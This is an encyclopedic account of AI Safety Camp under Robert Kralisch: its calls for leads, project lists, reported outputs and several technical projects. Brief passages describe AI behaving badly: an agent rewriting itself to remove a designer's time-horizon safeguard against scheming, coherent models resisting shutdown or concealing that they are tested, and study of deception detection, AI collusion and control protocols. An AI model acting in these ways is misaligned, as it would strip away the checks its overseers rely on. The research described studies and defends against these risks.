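# Robert Kralisch's AI Safety Camp posts and the projects they present

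## Kralisch, the camp and the call for project leads

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online programme in which small volunteer teams spend about three months on projects meant to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. People propose projects, the camp's organisers decide which to host, and others then apply to join a specific project's team. In its call for proposals, the camp says its purpose is to ensure that future AIs are "either reasonably safe or not built at all". It hosts both research on making AI systems safe and campaigns to stop or pause AI development. The tenth edition ran from January to April 2025 and the eleventh from January to April 2026.

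Robert Kralisch, one of the camp's organisers, is also an independent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He describes his background as cognitive science, including computational mathematics, neural networks and philosophy of mind. He also says he has closely studied the approach to alignment taken by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long pessimistic about controlling superintelligent AI. Before he began working for the camp, he had published several theoretical essays, including *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* and *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture*. He describes his role at the camp as research coordinator, evaluating and supporting technical and conceptual projects.

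Kralisch joined the organisers in 2024, between late April and late August. In AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, dated 29 April 2024, Linda Linsefors wrote that she and Remmelt Ellen had run the ninth edition, with 159 participants, as a staff of two. They had raised just enough to pay themselves for one more edition. Four months later, the call for the tenth edition listed Kralisch alongside them. He had led a project at the camp before he began judging other people's proposals. AI Safety Camp lists him as the research lead of a 2023 project comparing two frameworks for alignment research, with four team members. Linsefors and Ellen also led teams in that edition.

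Ellen looks after the projects that aim to stop or pause AI, and Kralisch looks after the conceptual and technical ones. Linsefors, who had helped organise the first camp, planned to step back to an advisory role after the tenth edition. AI Safety Camp later reported that she had returned to research.

### The yearly cycle and its posts

The calendar that Linsefors set out in April 2024 has barely changed since. The organisers plan in August, take applications from would-be leads in September and help them improve their proposals in October. Team members apply in November, the leads interview and choose them in December, and the teams work from mid-January to mid-April.

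In this cycle, the camp publishes a call for project leads, a list of the accepted projects, and a report on what the teams produced. These posts appear on LessWrong, a discussion site where much writing on AI safety is first published, and most also appear on the EA Forum, its counterpart in the effective altruism movement. The table lists the camp posts on Kralisch's LessWrong page up to April 2026, including fundraising appeals and an event notice.

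| Date | Post | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2024 | Call for leads, tenth edition | Linsefors, Ellen, Kralisch |
| 26 October 2024 | Project list, tenth edition | Kralisch, Linsefors, Ellen |
| 23 December 2024 | Funding case, eleventh edition | Ellen, with Kralisch as co-author |
| 21 January 2025 | Second funding appeal | Kralisch, alone or jointly |
| 5 September 2025 | Outputs of the tenth edition | Kralisch, alone or jointly |
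| 6 September 2025 | Call for leads, eleventh edition | Kralisch, Ellen |
| 4 November 2025 | Project list, eleventh edition | Kralisch, Ellen |
| 9 March 2026 | Fundraiser, twelfth edition | Kralisch, alone or jointly |
| 15 April 2026 | Notice of an online "unconference" | Kralisch, alone or jointly |

The first row is based on *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch, 2024). The names on the two project lists and the second call come from Kralisch's EA Forum profile. The list for the eleventh edition was posted there on 7 November, three days after it was posted on LessWrong. Linsefors is named first on the earliest post and is not named on the second call, which fits her departure.

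Kralisch inherited a working procedure for the calls and has kept most of it. The AI Alignment Forum credits the 2023 call to Linsefors and Ellen alone, and its opening is nearly word for word the same as the 2024 call's.

AI Safety Camp published the outputs post for its tenth edition more than four months after the final presentations and one day before the next call. In the post, it announced that applications would open within days. The timing let prospective leads see what earlier teams had managed in three months before committing to a plan.

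### From first draft to accepted project

Under the 2024 call, a prospective lead needed some research experience. They could meet this requirement with one year of a PhD, an earlier edition of the camp, a research internship at an AI safety organisation, or a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers. Other research experience could count too. A lead could take over somebody else's idea, provided they cited it and understood both the idea and their reasons for pursuing it. Every lead had to take an active part and spend at least ten hours a week on the camp. According to the page for AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, everyone who joins a team must commit the same ten hours and attend weekly meetings.

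The applicant then fills in a separate template for each proposal. AI Safety Camp tells applicants to write for a potential team member, and it publishes the final version of each accepted plan on its website. The template opens with a summary of 50 to 200 words, which the organisers reuse for publicity. The main body, under the heading "The non-summary", covers how success would reduce risk, what would have to be true about advanced AI and human society for that to work, the first step, and a backup plan. The template also includes a prompt to describe the most and least ambitious versions of the project. Further headings cover the final product (a paper, a blog post, a piece of software), possible harms, the skills the team needs, and the team's size, which is normally three to five people including the lead.

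Applicants could submit an unfinished draft. Anyone who applied by the deadline, 22 September in 2024, was guaranteed at least one individual call with an organiser about the proposal. The organiser whose ideas best matched the project would work on it with the applicant, mainly by commenting on the document, and former leads and a few other trusted people would add comments too. Applicants had until 20 October to revise. The organisers then judged the revised version and gave no weight to the first draft.

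That makes a poor start less damaging, which probably helps people who have an idea but little practice in writing research plans. Tristan Williams, a former lead, thought he had been one of them. He wrote in a comment on an AI Safety Camp fundraising page that he likely lacked the experience to lead a project in SPAR, another research programme, and that the camp had given him a chance because it assessed his application largely on the idea. One satisfied lead is weak evidence, but his experience matches what the procedure should produce. The procedure also takes up organisers' time. Linsefors called individual feedback on every proposal the biggest bottleneck in the system, and the amount of help applicants get beyond the one guaranteed call depends on how many people apply.

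Once a project is accepted, the organisers advertise it and structure the recruitment, but the lead reads the applications, interviews applicants and chooses the team. The camp's tenth edition received 405 applications for 32 projects, which gave many leads a real choice of applicants. Teams may continue after the final presentations, though the organisers advise against promising this at the outset.

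### The four criteria

The organisers judge a refined proposal on its theory of change, its plan and fit with the camp, its downside risk, and the person who would lead it.

A theory of change is an account of how the project's success would make the world safer. There has been some disagreement about how strictly the camp applies this requirement. Chris Leong, who led a project on AI advisers that help people act wisely, praised the camp warmly but wanted it to filter projects more. He thought the organisers avoided judging which directions were worth pursuing because participants are adults, and that this expected too much of people new to the field. Linsefors replied that every project already needed a theory of impact that made sense, and that this was one of the main criteria.

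Both descriptions can be true. In the funding case for the eleventh edition, the organisers wrote that a theory of change has to make sense under plausible assumptions, and that they may accept projects they do not regard as a priority. A project can pass this test of coherence while resting on a premise the organisers think unlikely, and a newcomer who sees the project on the list cannot easily tell. By March 2026 the organisers had moved some way towards Leong's position, announcing in their appeal for the twelfth edition that they intended to examine research assumptions more rigorously during applications.

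Plan and fit depend on whether a remote team can do the work in three months. For very ambitious projects, the organisers suggest setting a smaller goal for the camp itself.

Under downside risk, applicants have to consider how the project could make the world worse and how they would prevent it. The organisers state in the template that a project has no downside risk if its worst realistic result is that nothing happens. The danger they consider most common is that safety work speeds up AI capabilities. For instance, a better method for testing how well a model reasons is also useful to a company that wants a model that reasons better. The organisers reject any project that they think would enhance capabilities more than safety, which leaves room for work that advances both as long as safety gains more. The rule is blunter in the funding case, where the camp declines projects that enable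 capability work. Both versions depend on the organisers' forecast of how other people will use a result, and neither call gives a method for making that forecast.

The last criterion concerns the lead's skills, commitment and available time. The organisers explain that they will be recruiting people on the lead's behalf and need to know that the lead will not let the team down.

The first project on AI Safety Camp's 2024 list illustrates the criteria, though the assessment here is not the organisers' own. Chris Gerrby led the project, which aimed to help PauseAI grow. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. The project's theory of change is that a larger movement puts more pressure on governments, which then restrict AI development. The second step is doubtful because it assumes that public pressure can move policy in time. The plan and fit are less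 clear. A movement has no natural finishing point, and Gerrby's team of five ended up exploring several ways of enlarging one, so the advice to choose a smaller goal seems apt. The capabilities rule is hardly a concern, but Gerrby would have had to think about harms peculiar to campaigning, such as antagonising people whose support the movement needs later. The 2024 call also required leads to have research experience, which is a poor guide to whether someone can recruit and organise volunteers.

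### What changed in the 2025 call

The organisers corrected that mismatch a year later, in the call of September 2025. They kept the research requirement for research projects and wrote a separate one for projects to stop harmful AI development. Leads of these projects must already have overseen work in the area concerned, or must send a solid plan for recruiting and relying on teammates who have. The organisers give the example of a project to build bargaining power among tech workers, which requires experience of doing that. The call also replaced "research lead" with "project lead" throughout, which fits the change in requirements.

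The rest of the text is mostly the same. It keeps the four criteria, the capabilities rule, the guaranteed call, the ten-hour minimum and the sentence about AIs that are reasonably safe or not built at all. Applicants could now submit at most two proposals, whereas the 2024 call set no limit (in both years one person could lead only one project). The organisers gave no reason for the cap, but given what Linsefors had said about feedback, it looks like a way to limit the demands on their time. The new call also dropped a section on spending the camp in person at the EA Hotel, a residence in Blackpool.

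The timetable also became tighter. In 2024 applicants had thirty days between the call and the first deadline, then four weeks to revise. In 2025 they had twenty-two days, then three weeks to revise. The organisers planned to publish the accepted projects on 25 October 2025, but the list appeared on LessWrong on 4 November, and AI Safety Camp gave prospective team members until 23 November to apply, a week later than the call had said.

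For many applicants, the most important change was probably in the stipends. In 2024 a lead could apply for $1,500 for the whole programme, or about $10 an hour for ten hours a week over nearly fifteen weeks. The rate for team members was $1,000, but the organisers warned that they might be able to pay only those from lower-income countries, and according to the funding case they did lack the money to pay the rest. By September 2025 they had no stipend funds. If a grant arrived around the start of October, it would go only to participants living in low-income countries, and leads elsewhere would have to work unpaid. A later donation page shows that some money did come in, as matched funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, set aside partly for low-income stipends in the edition then approaching. Leong had written that his stipend eased his worries about money and let him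 concentrate on the project. Without stipends, people who already have a secure income can more easily commit to ten hours a week, which may affect who proposes projects.

*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists team applications for the early 2027 edition as open from 13 to 29 November 2026, about a week less than in the 2024 call. Team members apply to projects that the camp has already accepted, so if the organisers kept to their usual order, they had chosen the new leads by the time applications opened.

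## What the project lists contain

People who want to join a team choose from the project list. For the tenth edition, AI Safety Camp sorted its 32 projects under seven headings. Each entry has a number, a title, the project lead's name and a summary.

The leads use the summary in very different ways. In the eleventh edition's list, Remmelt Ellen described his project in one 20-word sentence as a writers' circle for drafting critiques of AI companies' safety failures. The tenth edition's entry for Autostructures, a project on AI interfaces for research, is a mock interview that runs well past the template's 200-word limit. Joel Christoph's entry in the eleventh list comes closest to a short proposal. He wanted to simulate a market in permits for large AI training runs, and he gives his method, intended products, a theory of change and a promise to do no work on capabilities.

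Most entries give the subject, the rough method and what the team hopes to produce. It is much harder to tell from them whether the project is likely to work. Leads mostly leave the backup plan and the skills they need to the full plan, and few state the premises their project depends on. One exception is Anton Zheltoukhov, whose summary begins with the assumption that better prompting and better software around existing language models could greatly improve their performance without further training.

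Some leads had not settled what their team would do. Roland Pihlakas offered three possible projects and said he would run whichever attracted the most interest. Leong invited people to pursue anything within his topic, so long as they trained the AI advisers to imitate wise people, and warned that this would demand more independence. In the eleventh list, Jonathan Kallay gave an initial plan for increasing consumers' leverage over AI companies but expected the participants to negotiate the real one. Two projects in the tenth list, a proposal for limiting the computing power used to train AI and a video campaign against AI development, had no lead and could not go ahead without one. Both teams later reported on their work, so both evidently found a lead.

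In the comments under the tenth list, one reader who had noticed a link between two projects had to ask how to contact the lead of one of them. Another comment explained that the 17 November deadline was soft, that many leads would start choosing their teams after that date, and that an application sent a day late would probably fare no worse.

AI Safety Camp leaves applicants to judge the projects. Its homepage for the eleventh edition described a range of views among them, from working to align AI with all humans or prevent its misuse, to believing that fully autonomous AI can never stay safe and so nobody should build it. The organisers asked readers, "Which projects listed below do you believe in?" Newcomers therefore face the difficulty that Leong described.

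People can apply to any number of projects but can join only one team, to which they commit ten hours a week. The organisers explained in a comment on the tenth list that when they had let people join two teams, those people usually ran out of time and dropped out of one. Participants may still help other teams without joining them. Some probably did, since AI Safety Camp's post on the tenth edition's outputs lists four full names on two teams each.

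### The tenth edition by category

The table gives the seven headings of the tenth list. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, and a jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. The last column counts the names on the teams in the outputs post, including supervisors, facilitators and the four members of an interpretability team that was not on the original list.

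| Category | Projects listed | Share | Listed projects that reported | Names on teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop/Pause AI | 5 | 16% | 4 | 22 |
| Evaluating risks | 6 | 19% | 4 | 21 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 4 | 13% | 4 | 48 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9% | 3 | 11 |
| Preventing jailbreaks and misuse | 3 | 9% | 2 | 13 |
| Training aligned or helper AIs | 5 | 16% | 5 | 39 |
| Other | 6 | 19% | 4 | 20 |
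| Total | 32 | 100% | 26 | 174 |

About a sixth of the projects come under Stop/Pause AI, but the heading is loose. It includes Marcel Mir Teijeiro's course on gaps in the law that AI could exploit, which is policy education and does not ask for a pause. Without the course, four projects remain, or about 13%. The organisers put another legal project, Pooja Khatri's on rights for AI systems, under "Other". Campaigning and policy projects across all headings total six, or 19%.

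Another possible addition is Ellen's project to prove mathematically that people could not control fully autonomous AI well enough to stay safe. The organisers listed it as risk evaluation, but a successful proof would be a powerful argument for stopping. Including it brings the total to seven projects, or 22% of the list. By any of these counts, technical and conceptual research makes up more than three quarters of the list.

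Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason and decide, accounts for 9% of the projects. The count rises to five, or 16%, if one also includes two projects in neighbouring theory. These are Ellen's proof and Will Petillo's project on simulator theory, which treats a language model as something that simulates characters and is not itself an agent.

Each category's share of the listed projects reflects fairly well what applicants could choose from, but the people on teams were distributed rather differently. Mechanistic interpretability had an eighth of the projects but 28% of the names on teams, largely because Valentin Slepukhin's project on differential equations had a team of 23. Autostructures had a team of 16, and together these two teams account for more than a fifth of all the names. Stop/Pause AI falls to 13% when counting names instead of projects,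 and agent foundations falls to 6%.

### Which projects reported

The outputs post has 27 reports. They cover 26 of the 32 projects on the original list (81%) and one that was not on it, Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Control. That team studied how to detect deception from a model's internal activity. One of its four members, Shivam Raval, also appears on another interpretability team.

Six listed projects have no report:

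- Felix De Simone's project on lobbying and public conversations for PauseAI
- Jan Batzner's on tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear
- Zheltoukhov's on untapped abilities in existing models
- Domenic Rosati's on preventing models from learning to pursue harmful rewards
- Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir's on a market-like way of rating answers that people find hard to judge
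- Jason Bono's on causal models that humans can interpret

The organisers do not explain why six projects have no report. A lead may have failed to recruit a team, abandoned the work halfway, or finished it without sending in a report, so a missing report does not show that a project failed. The six projects are spread across four categories, with two under risk evaluation, two under "Other", and one each under Stop/Pause AI and jailbreaks.

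Four of the teams that did report had changed their subject:

| Lead | Announced subject | Reported subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sohaib Imran | Whether models exploit flaws in their training rewards after reading about them | Whether larger models update their beliefs more consistently with probability theory |
| Alice Rigg | A network design that is easier to interpret | Errors in a common interpretability tool, and whether models plan ahead |
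| Lukasz Bartoszcze | Model safety across languages | A survey of methods for reading and editing a model's internal representations |
| Nell Watson | Simple ways to steer a model with extra context | An overseer that checks an AI agent's plans against general and personal rules |

Watson's project changed the least, since her overseer also works by giving a model context about what people want. Rigg's and Bartoszcze's projects changed but kept their original titles, so a reader who matched the two posts by title alone would miss both changes.

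Other teams kept their subject but became less ambitious. Ellen's team had set out to construct a proof and reported a first exploratory step. Leong's team had planned to train AI advisers and reported on why wise AI is worth researching and what to do next. One would expect this from three months of part-time work. Still, about 15% of the listed projects that reported had moved to something noticeably different. Someone who applied because of a particular research question was taking a risk they would not have learned about from the summary.

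### The eleventh edition

The following year, the list shrank to 27 projects in AI Safety Camp's post for the eleventh edition. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, an event listing that cites the camp's website, gives the same total. The organisers had hoped to host more projects, and their funding case for that edition estimated that an extra $230,000 would cover stipends and ease their workload enough to host 40. The shortage of stipend money may help explain the smaller list, but fewer good proposals or stricter selection could also explain it.

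The next table groups the 27 projects by the subject of their summaries. It includes the leads' names so that readers can easily check the grouping, which differs from the camp's own headings.

| Subject | Projects | Share | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns to warn about, oppose or halt AI development | 5 | 19% | Dr Waku, Ellen, Finn, Petillo, Yakko |
| Public and consumer influence over AI products | 3 | 11% | García Toro, Kallay, Al Ramiah |
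| Policy and governance | 2 | 7% | Christoph, Ledesma |
| Testing for risky behaviour | 6 | 22% | Tran, Singh, Leitgab, Sun, Ravindra and Harris, Eswaran |
| Arguments about the nature of the risk | 3 | 11% | Sahil, Herrington, Farr |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 3 | 11% | Shenk, Skapars, Krampis |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 4% | Heitzig |
| Aligned systems and helpful interfaces | 2 | 7% | Schoneveld, Watson |
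| Protocols for controlling untrusted AI | 1 | 4% | Kendiukhov |
| Unclassified | 1 | 4% | Koorndijk |

Campaigning and policy grew the most. The first three rows contain ten projects (37%), compared with six (19%) in the tenth edition on the same broad count. On a narrower count, limited to campaigns and plans for halting AI, the share rose from about 13% to 19%. Because the lists are short, moving one project changes a share by three or four percentage points, so the narrow rise could easily be noise. The broad rise looks more solid, since the number of such projects went up by four while the whole list shrank by five.

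Much of that growth is in work that does not ask for a halt. Kallay wanted consumers to put pressure on AI companies as an alternative to protests for bans. Ananthi Al Ramiah proposed studying how communities can influence AI deployment, partly in response to critics who think a mass movement for AI safety could backfire. Manuela García Toro's project was about the psychological harm that chatbots and therapy apps may cause. One could reasonably count it as research on risks instead, which would make the broad share 33%.

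The share of projects on risk evaluation also grew, from 19% in the tenth edition to 33% (nine projects) in the eleventh. The eleventh edition's figure combines its two rows on risk, because the tenth edition's heading covered both theory and experiments. Some of the questions are also new. Helena Tran and Anushri Eswaran each proposed to study AI systems that collude with one another.

Work on building or hardening AI systems declined. The number of projects mainly about preventing jailbreaks and misuse fell from three to zero, although Preeti Ravindra and Evan Harris planned to examine security weaknesses in AI agents. Projects on training aligned or helpful AIs fell from five to two. Interpretability's share of the projects barely changed.

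Agent foundations may have shrunk, depending on which projects are counted. Only Jobst Heitzig's project clearly belongs there. He set out to design agents that gently increase human power and do not maximise a goal of their own. But Sahil asked why AI struggles to hold together as a coherent agent, and Matt Farr asked what happens to safety methods if AI moves to new kinds of architecture. Counting their projects too would bring the category to three, the same as the year before.

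At least one label, policy and governance, seems to be new. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker lists it among the camp's areas of work, along with stopping or pausing AI, mechanistic interpretability, agent foundations and evaluations. The tenth list had no policy heading, so a law course was grouped with the protest campaigns. Some projects also changed names. Luciana Ledesma renamed her governance project so late that the application form still showed the old title.

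Many of the camp's project leads come from its earlier teams. Ten of the 27 projects had a lead or co-lead who had been on a team in the tenth edition, and an eleventh did if the "Finn" on the new list is Finn van der Velde of the earlier Stop AI campaign. Ellen, Petillo, Sahil and Watson had led projects before. The others had been ordinary team members a few months earlier, including García Toro and Al Ramiah, who had both worked on Stop/Pause AI projects. Part of the growth in campaigning and public influence projects therefore came from people who had already taken part in the camp. Groundless Alignment, a group with its own approach to AI design, recruited for three of the projects, including Autostructures and Sahil's.

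### How the mix compares with other programmes

The camp's list is small beside that of SPAR, which offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. About 45 were in policy and governance and 18 in mechanistic interpretability, or roughly 35% and 14% of 130. (SPAR's figures for its research areas add up to 166, so some projects count in more than one.)

SPAR's policy share looks much like the camp's 37%, but the work is different. Its policy projects cover areas such as international agreements, national policy and the governance of AI companies, and it doesn't list campaigning to halt AI. Of the camp's projects in this group, only Christoph's and Ledesma's, and perhaps Petillo's model of the routes to a treaty, would fit easily with SPAR's. Most of the others aim to organise or persuade the public.

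In December 2026, Pranjal Garg published a wider comparison, *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which draws on the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal Research and AI Safety Camp. Garg labelled each entry with its research themes to find out where the field is "betting on training the next line of researchers". Some entries are single projects, while others are mentor streams, which describe a mentor's general line of work. Even within AI Safety Camp, one entry can represent two people or 23.

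The idea of a bet also fits the camp less well than it fits a programme built around chosen mentors, because the camp's list largely shows which projects people were willing to lead.

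## Agent foundations and other technical projects

Two of the tenth edition's three agent-foundations projects built on theory that predated their teams. Abram Demski had already drafted a paper on trust between agents, and by December 2024 there was a paper on the framework that Matthias Mayer wanted to extend. Johannes Mayer, who led the third project, wanted to build intelligence without training it.

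### Trust between an agent and its successor

Demski's project, Understanding Trust, was about the tiling problem, in which one agent, the predecessor, can modify another, the successor. The two are usually the same agent at different times, so the problem is about self-modification. In AI Safety Camp's project list, Demski explains that a set of properties "tiles" if, when both predecessor and successor have those properties, self-modification is guaranteed to preserve them.

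A moving one-hour horizon is a simple example of a property that fails to tile. An agent with this horizon cares only about the points it will earn in the next hour. At 12:30 it will have to choose between 3 points at 12:45 and 5 points at 1:15, and it will take the 5 because both fall within its hour. At noon, however, it places no value on points after 1:00, so it would rather have the 3. If the agent can rewrite itself at noon, it has a reason to replace the moving horizon with a fixed deadline of 1:00. An agent that valued all points equally, whenever they came, would have no such reason. A designer might have chosen the moving horizon as a safety measure to discourage long-term scheming, and the agent would have a reason to remove it.

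Demski hoped to find conditions under which AI systems will want to keep their safety-relevant properties, and those under which people can justifiably trust an AI system. He also wanted to use tiling to test theories of rational choice, since it is odd for a theory to imply that its followers should abandon it.

The problem goes back to work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in 2013. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes their agent as trying to make sure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals, and adds a harder version in which the successor is also more intelligent. The early work dealt with logical agents, which act only when they can prove that an action meets some criterion. To hand over to a successor that also acts on proofs, such an agent must accept that whatever the successor proves is true, which means trusting its own reasoning if both use the same axioms.

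Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks this. Roughly, a consistent formal system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent reasoning within such a system therefore cannot affirm in general that its own reasoning is sound, even before it modifies anything. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would reason less powerfully than the last. However, the paper also describes two earlier constructions of endless chains of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

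*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead studies agents that reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong had already noted that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents, but he had not shown that any of their properties tiles. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the option with the best probability-weighted outcome. It considers several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in.

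Counterfactual mugging, a well-known puzzle, shows why that helps. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After heads, an agent that considers only its present situation refuses, because paying would just lose it $100. Before the toss, that agent would therefore have wanted to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so in this case it has no reason to rewrite itself.

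These results rest on a strong idealisation. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski explains that the paper treated self-modifying actions as a distinct class whose effects are known and certain. A company retraining a language model can't be certain of the effects. His later paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which he considers an incremental improvement.

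Demski acknowledges that the paper was both an input to the camp project and an output of it. His four team members, Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport, helped revise the draft, and Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors. Most weeks, Demski also gave a talk on his research agenda and met each of them individually. He recorded the talks to publish them, but he dislikes listening to himself and found the editing hard, so only two were online by mid-January 2026, with more to come. The weekly meetings continued long after the camp and were open to newcomers. In a field this small, a standing research group may matter more than the revisions to one paper. Demski has since moved towards more realistic agents. According to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, his question is when one learning process with bounded rationality should come to trust another.

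### Factored spaces and hand-designed intelligence

Matthias Mayer's project was about inferring what depends on what. Factored space models, which Scott Garrabrant introduced as finite factored sets, describe a world as a product of independent factors. A variable is any quantity computable from the factors. Two variables are structurally independent if they depend on disjoint sets of factors.

Two coins, A and B, are tossed, and M records whether they match. A and B are structurally independent because each depends only on its own toss. If B is fair, A and M are also statistically independent, since the coins match half the time whether A lands heads or tails. If B instead lands heads 70% of the time, the coins match with probability 70% when A is heads and 30% when A is tails, so knowing A helps predict M. The earlier independence resulted from B being fair. A and M are not structurally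 independent in either case, because both depend on the toss of A.

*Factored space models* (2024) includes a proof that two variables are structurally independent, given a third, exactly when they are statistically independent given that third variable under every way of assigning probabilities to the separate factors. The definition of structural independence extends a standard rule for reading independence off a causal graph. According to Mayer's proposal, it also better handles deterministic relationships, such as the one that fixes M once both coins have landed. That is useful for discussing causes at several levels of description, where the large-scale facts are functions of the small-scale ones. The framework also gives a notion of time. In the example, A comes before M because M depends on everything that A depends on, and more.

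Mayer's team of three planned to apply this work to agents, interventions and efficient inference. In the outputs post, AI Safety Camp reports progress on the theory, which is meant to help design interpretable AI systems, and lists a worked document and a short talk. The post describes no specific new result for any of the three applications, and the main theorem predates the camp.

Johannes Mayer's Understand Intelligence was much more ambitious, proposing to design the algorithms of intelligence directly. Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody writes down the method the system ends up using. With a route planner, a programmer writes the search procedure and can explain every step, and a road closure changes only the map. Mayer wanted a general system to have the same division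 between fixed algorithms and a changeable model of the world, because a system that cannot modify its algorithms is easier to reason about. People would then give it one narrow but decisive task, such as uploading a human mind.

The first step was to find useful structure in a simple world, both in the changes between states ("grab object") and within a state ("tree"). His team of three reported conceptual and theoretical progress on learning patterns in simple, open-ended environments, along with a website and a talk. This is far from the goal, though three people could hardly have got much closer in three months. The plan itself also has two problems. First, fixed algorithms do not guarantee a readable world model, and a world model rich enough for uploading a mind might be as hard to inspect as a trained network. Second, if the project succeeded, it would produce a recipe for general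 intelligence that others could use for less careful purposes, which is the kind of harm the camp's capabilities rule is meant to prevent.

### Are language models agents, and do they reason like them?

Demski's theory applies to agents with coherent beliefs and goals. It is unclear how well that description fits a language model. Several teams in the tenth edition worked on parts of this question.

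Will Petillo's team compared viewing a language model as a tool, as an agent, and as a simulator. Simulator theory, which is also one of Kralisch's stated interests, starts from the fact that these models learn to continue text. Given the opening of a conversation with a doctor, a model continues it as a doctor might, and on this view the doctor's goals belong to the simulated character, not the network. The risks then depend heavily on which characters the model is prompted to simulate, and on whether further training makes it more like a single agent. Petillo had proposed one blog post, but his team of five produced a LessWrong sequence, *Simulators vs Agents*, which aims to clarify concepts and contains no experimental results.

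Sohaib Imran's team ran an experiment to test whether larger language models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*). Under the theorem, the new odds of one hypothesis over another equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

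One of their test items concerns somebody's favourite author. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially gives Jane Austen twice the probability of William Shakespeare, and assigns the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" three times the probability coming from an Austen fan as from a Shakespeare fan. After reading that sentence, the model should give Austen six times the probability of Shakespeare. If it gives her only three times the probability, it has updated in the right direction but not far enough.

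The team used GPT-4o to generate items in ten categories. They then computed the expected and actual changes, on a logarithmic scale, for 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation. The correlation between the two is their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. They also fitted a line relating actual to expected changes. Its slope, the update gradient, would be 1 for a perfect reasoner. The table compares a small and a large model from each family, with sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

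| Model family | Sizes compared | Coherence coefficient | Update gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

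In every family, larger models scored higher on the coefficient, which correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of size across all the models tested. This shows that larger models update more consistently, but not that they update correctly, because a model that always moved exactly a third of the distance Bayes' theorem requires (on the logarithmic scale) would score a perfect 1. Every model changed its beliefs too little, and even the best gradient was less than half of what the theorem requires.

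Imran and colleagues preferred a correlation because an error-based measure gives a perfect score to a model that assigns equal probability to every word, since such a model never updates and its probabilities imply that it shouldn't. They suspect that an earlier study found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because it relied on an error measure.

The study covers only models that had not been further trained as chatbots, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025. It also treats the probability a model gives to a string of words as its degree of belief, and the team doubts whether that captures the beliefs that guide a model's actions. The safety argument depends on those beliefs. The team suggests that coherent models would be easier to predict but harder to keep information from, including the fact that they are being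 tested. If their preferences were coherent too, they would behave more like the goal-maximising agents that theorists expect to resist shutdown. The study's result concerns guesses about somebody's favourite novelist, so it is only weak evidence for this argument. The measure has still proved useful. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies it to models playing games, both to the beliefs they state and to those that a simple classifier reads from their internal activity.

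A team led by Egg Syntax asked whether language models can do science in an unfamiliar world. *Numberwang* reported a pilot experiment in January 2025 in which 11 models tried to discover ten hidden rules about lists of whole numbers, such as "the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers". For each rule, the model saw three lists that obeyed it, then proposed five more at a time to test its ideas, for up to 19 rounds.

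On average, the models found 11% of the rules. Four found none and five found one, while OpenAI's o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. Apart from basic formatting errors, the main fault was confirmation bias. If the rule is "strictly increasing" and a model guesses "each number is two more than the last", every list that fits its guess, such as 8, 10, 12, also fits the rule. Only a list that breaks its guess, such as 1, 5, 6, would expose the mistake, and the models often failed to try one even though the prompt told them to.

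Each model attempted each of the ten rules only once, so a difference between three and four successes means very little. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the top scorer, also judged the final answers, including its own, leniently and by majority of three verdicts. But the scores may understate what the models can do, because the team held back from some ways of improving performance to avoid advancing the ability it was measuring.

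Some of the rules had probably appeared in the models' training data. The main experiment avoided this by using randomly generated worlds. A world might contain objects called zorples, each with a numerical "zibblosity", and an operation, "splorficating", that doubles it. The model chooses experiments, an automated assistant reports the results, and the model must work out the laws. eggsyntax (2024) explains in *zorple-science* that the nonsense words avoid the associations of real words, and that any insight into a world must be new because each world exists only for one run.

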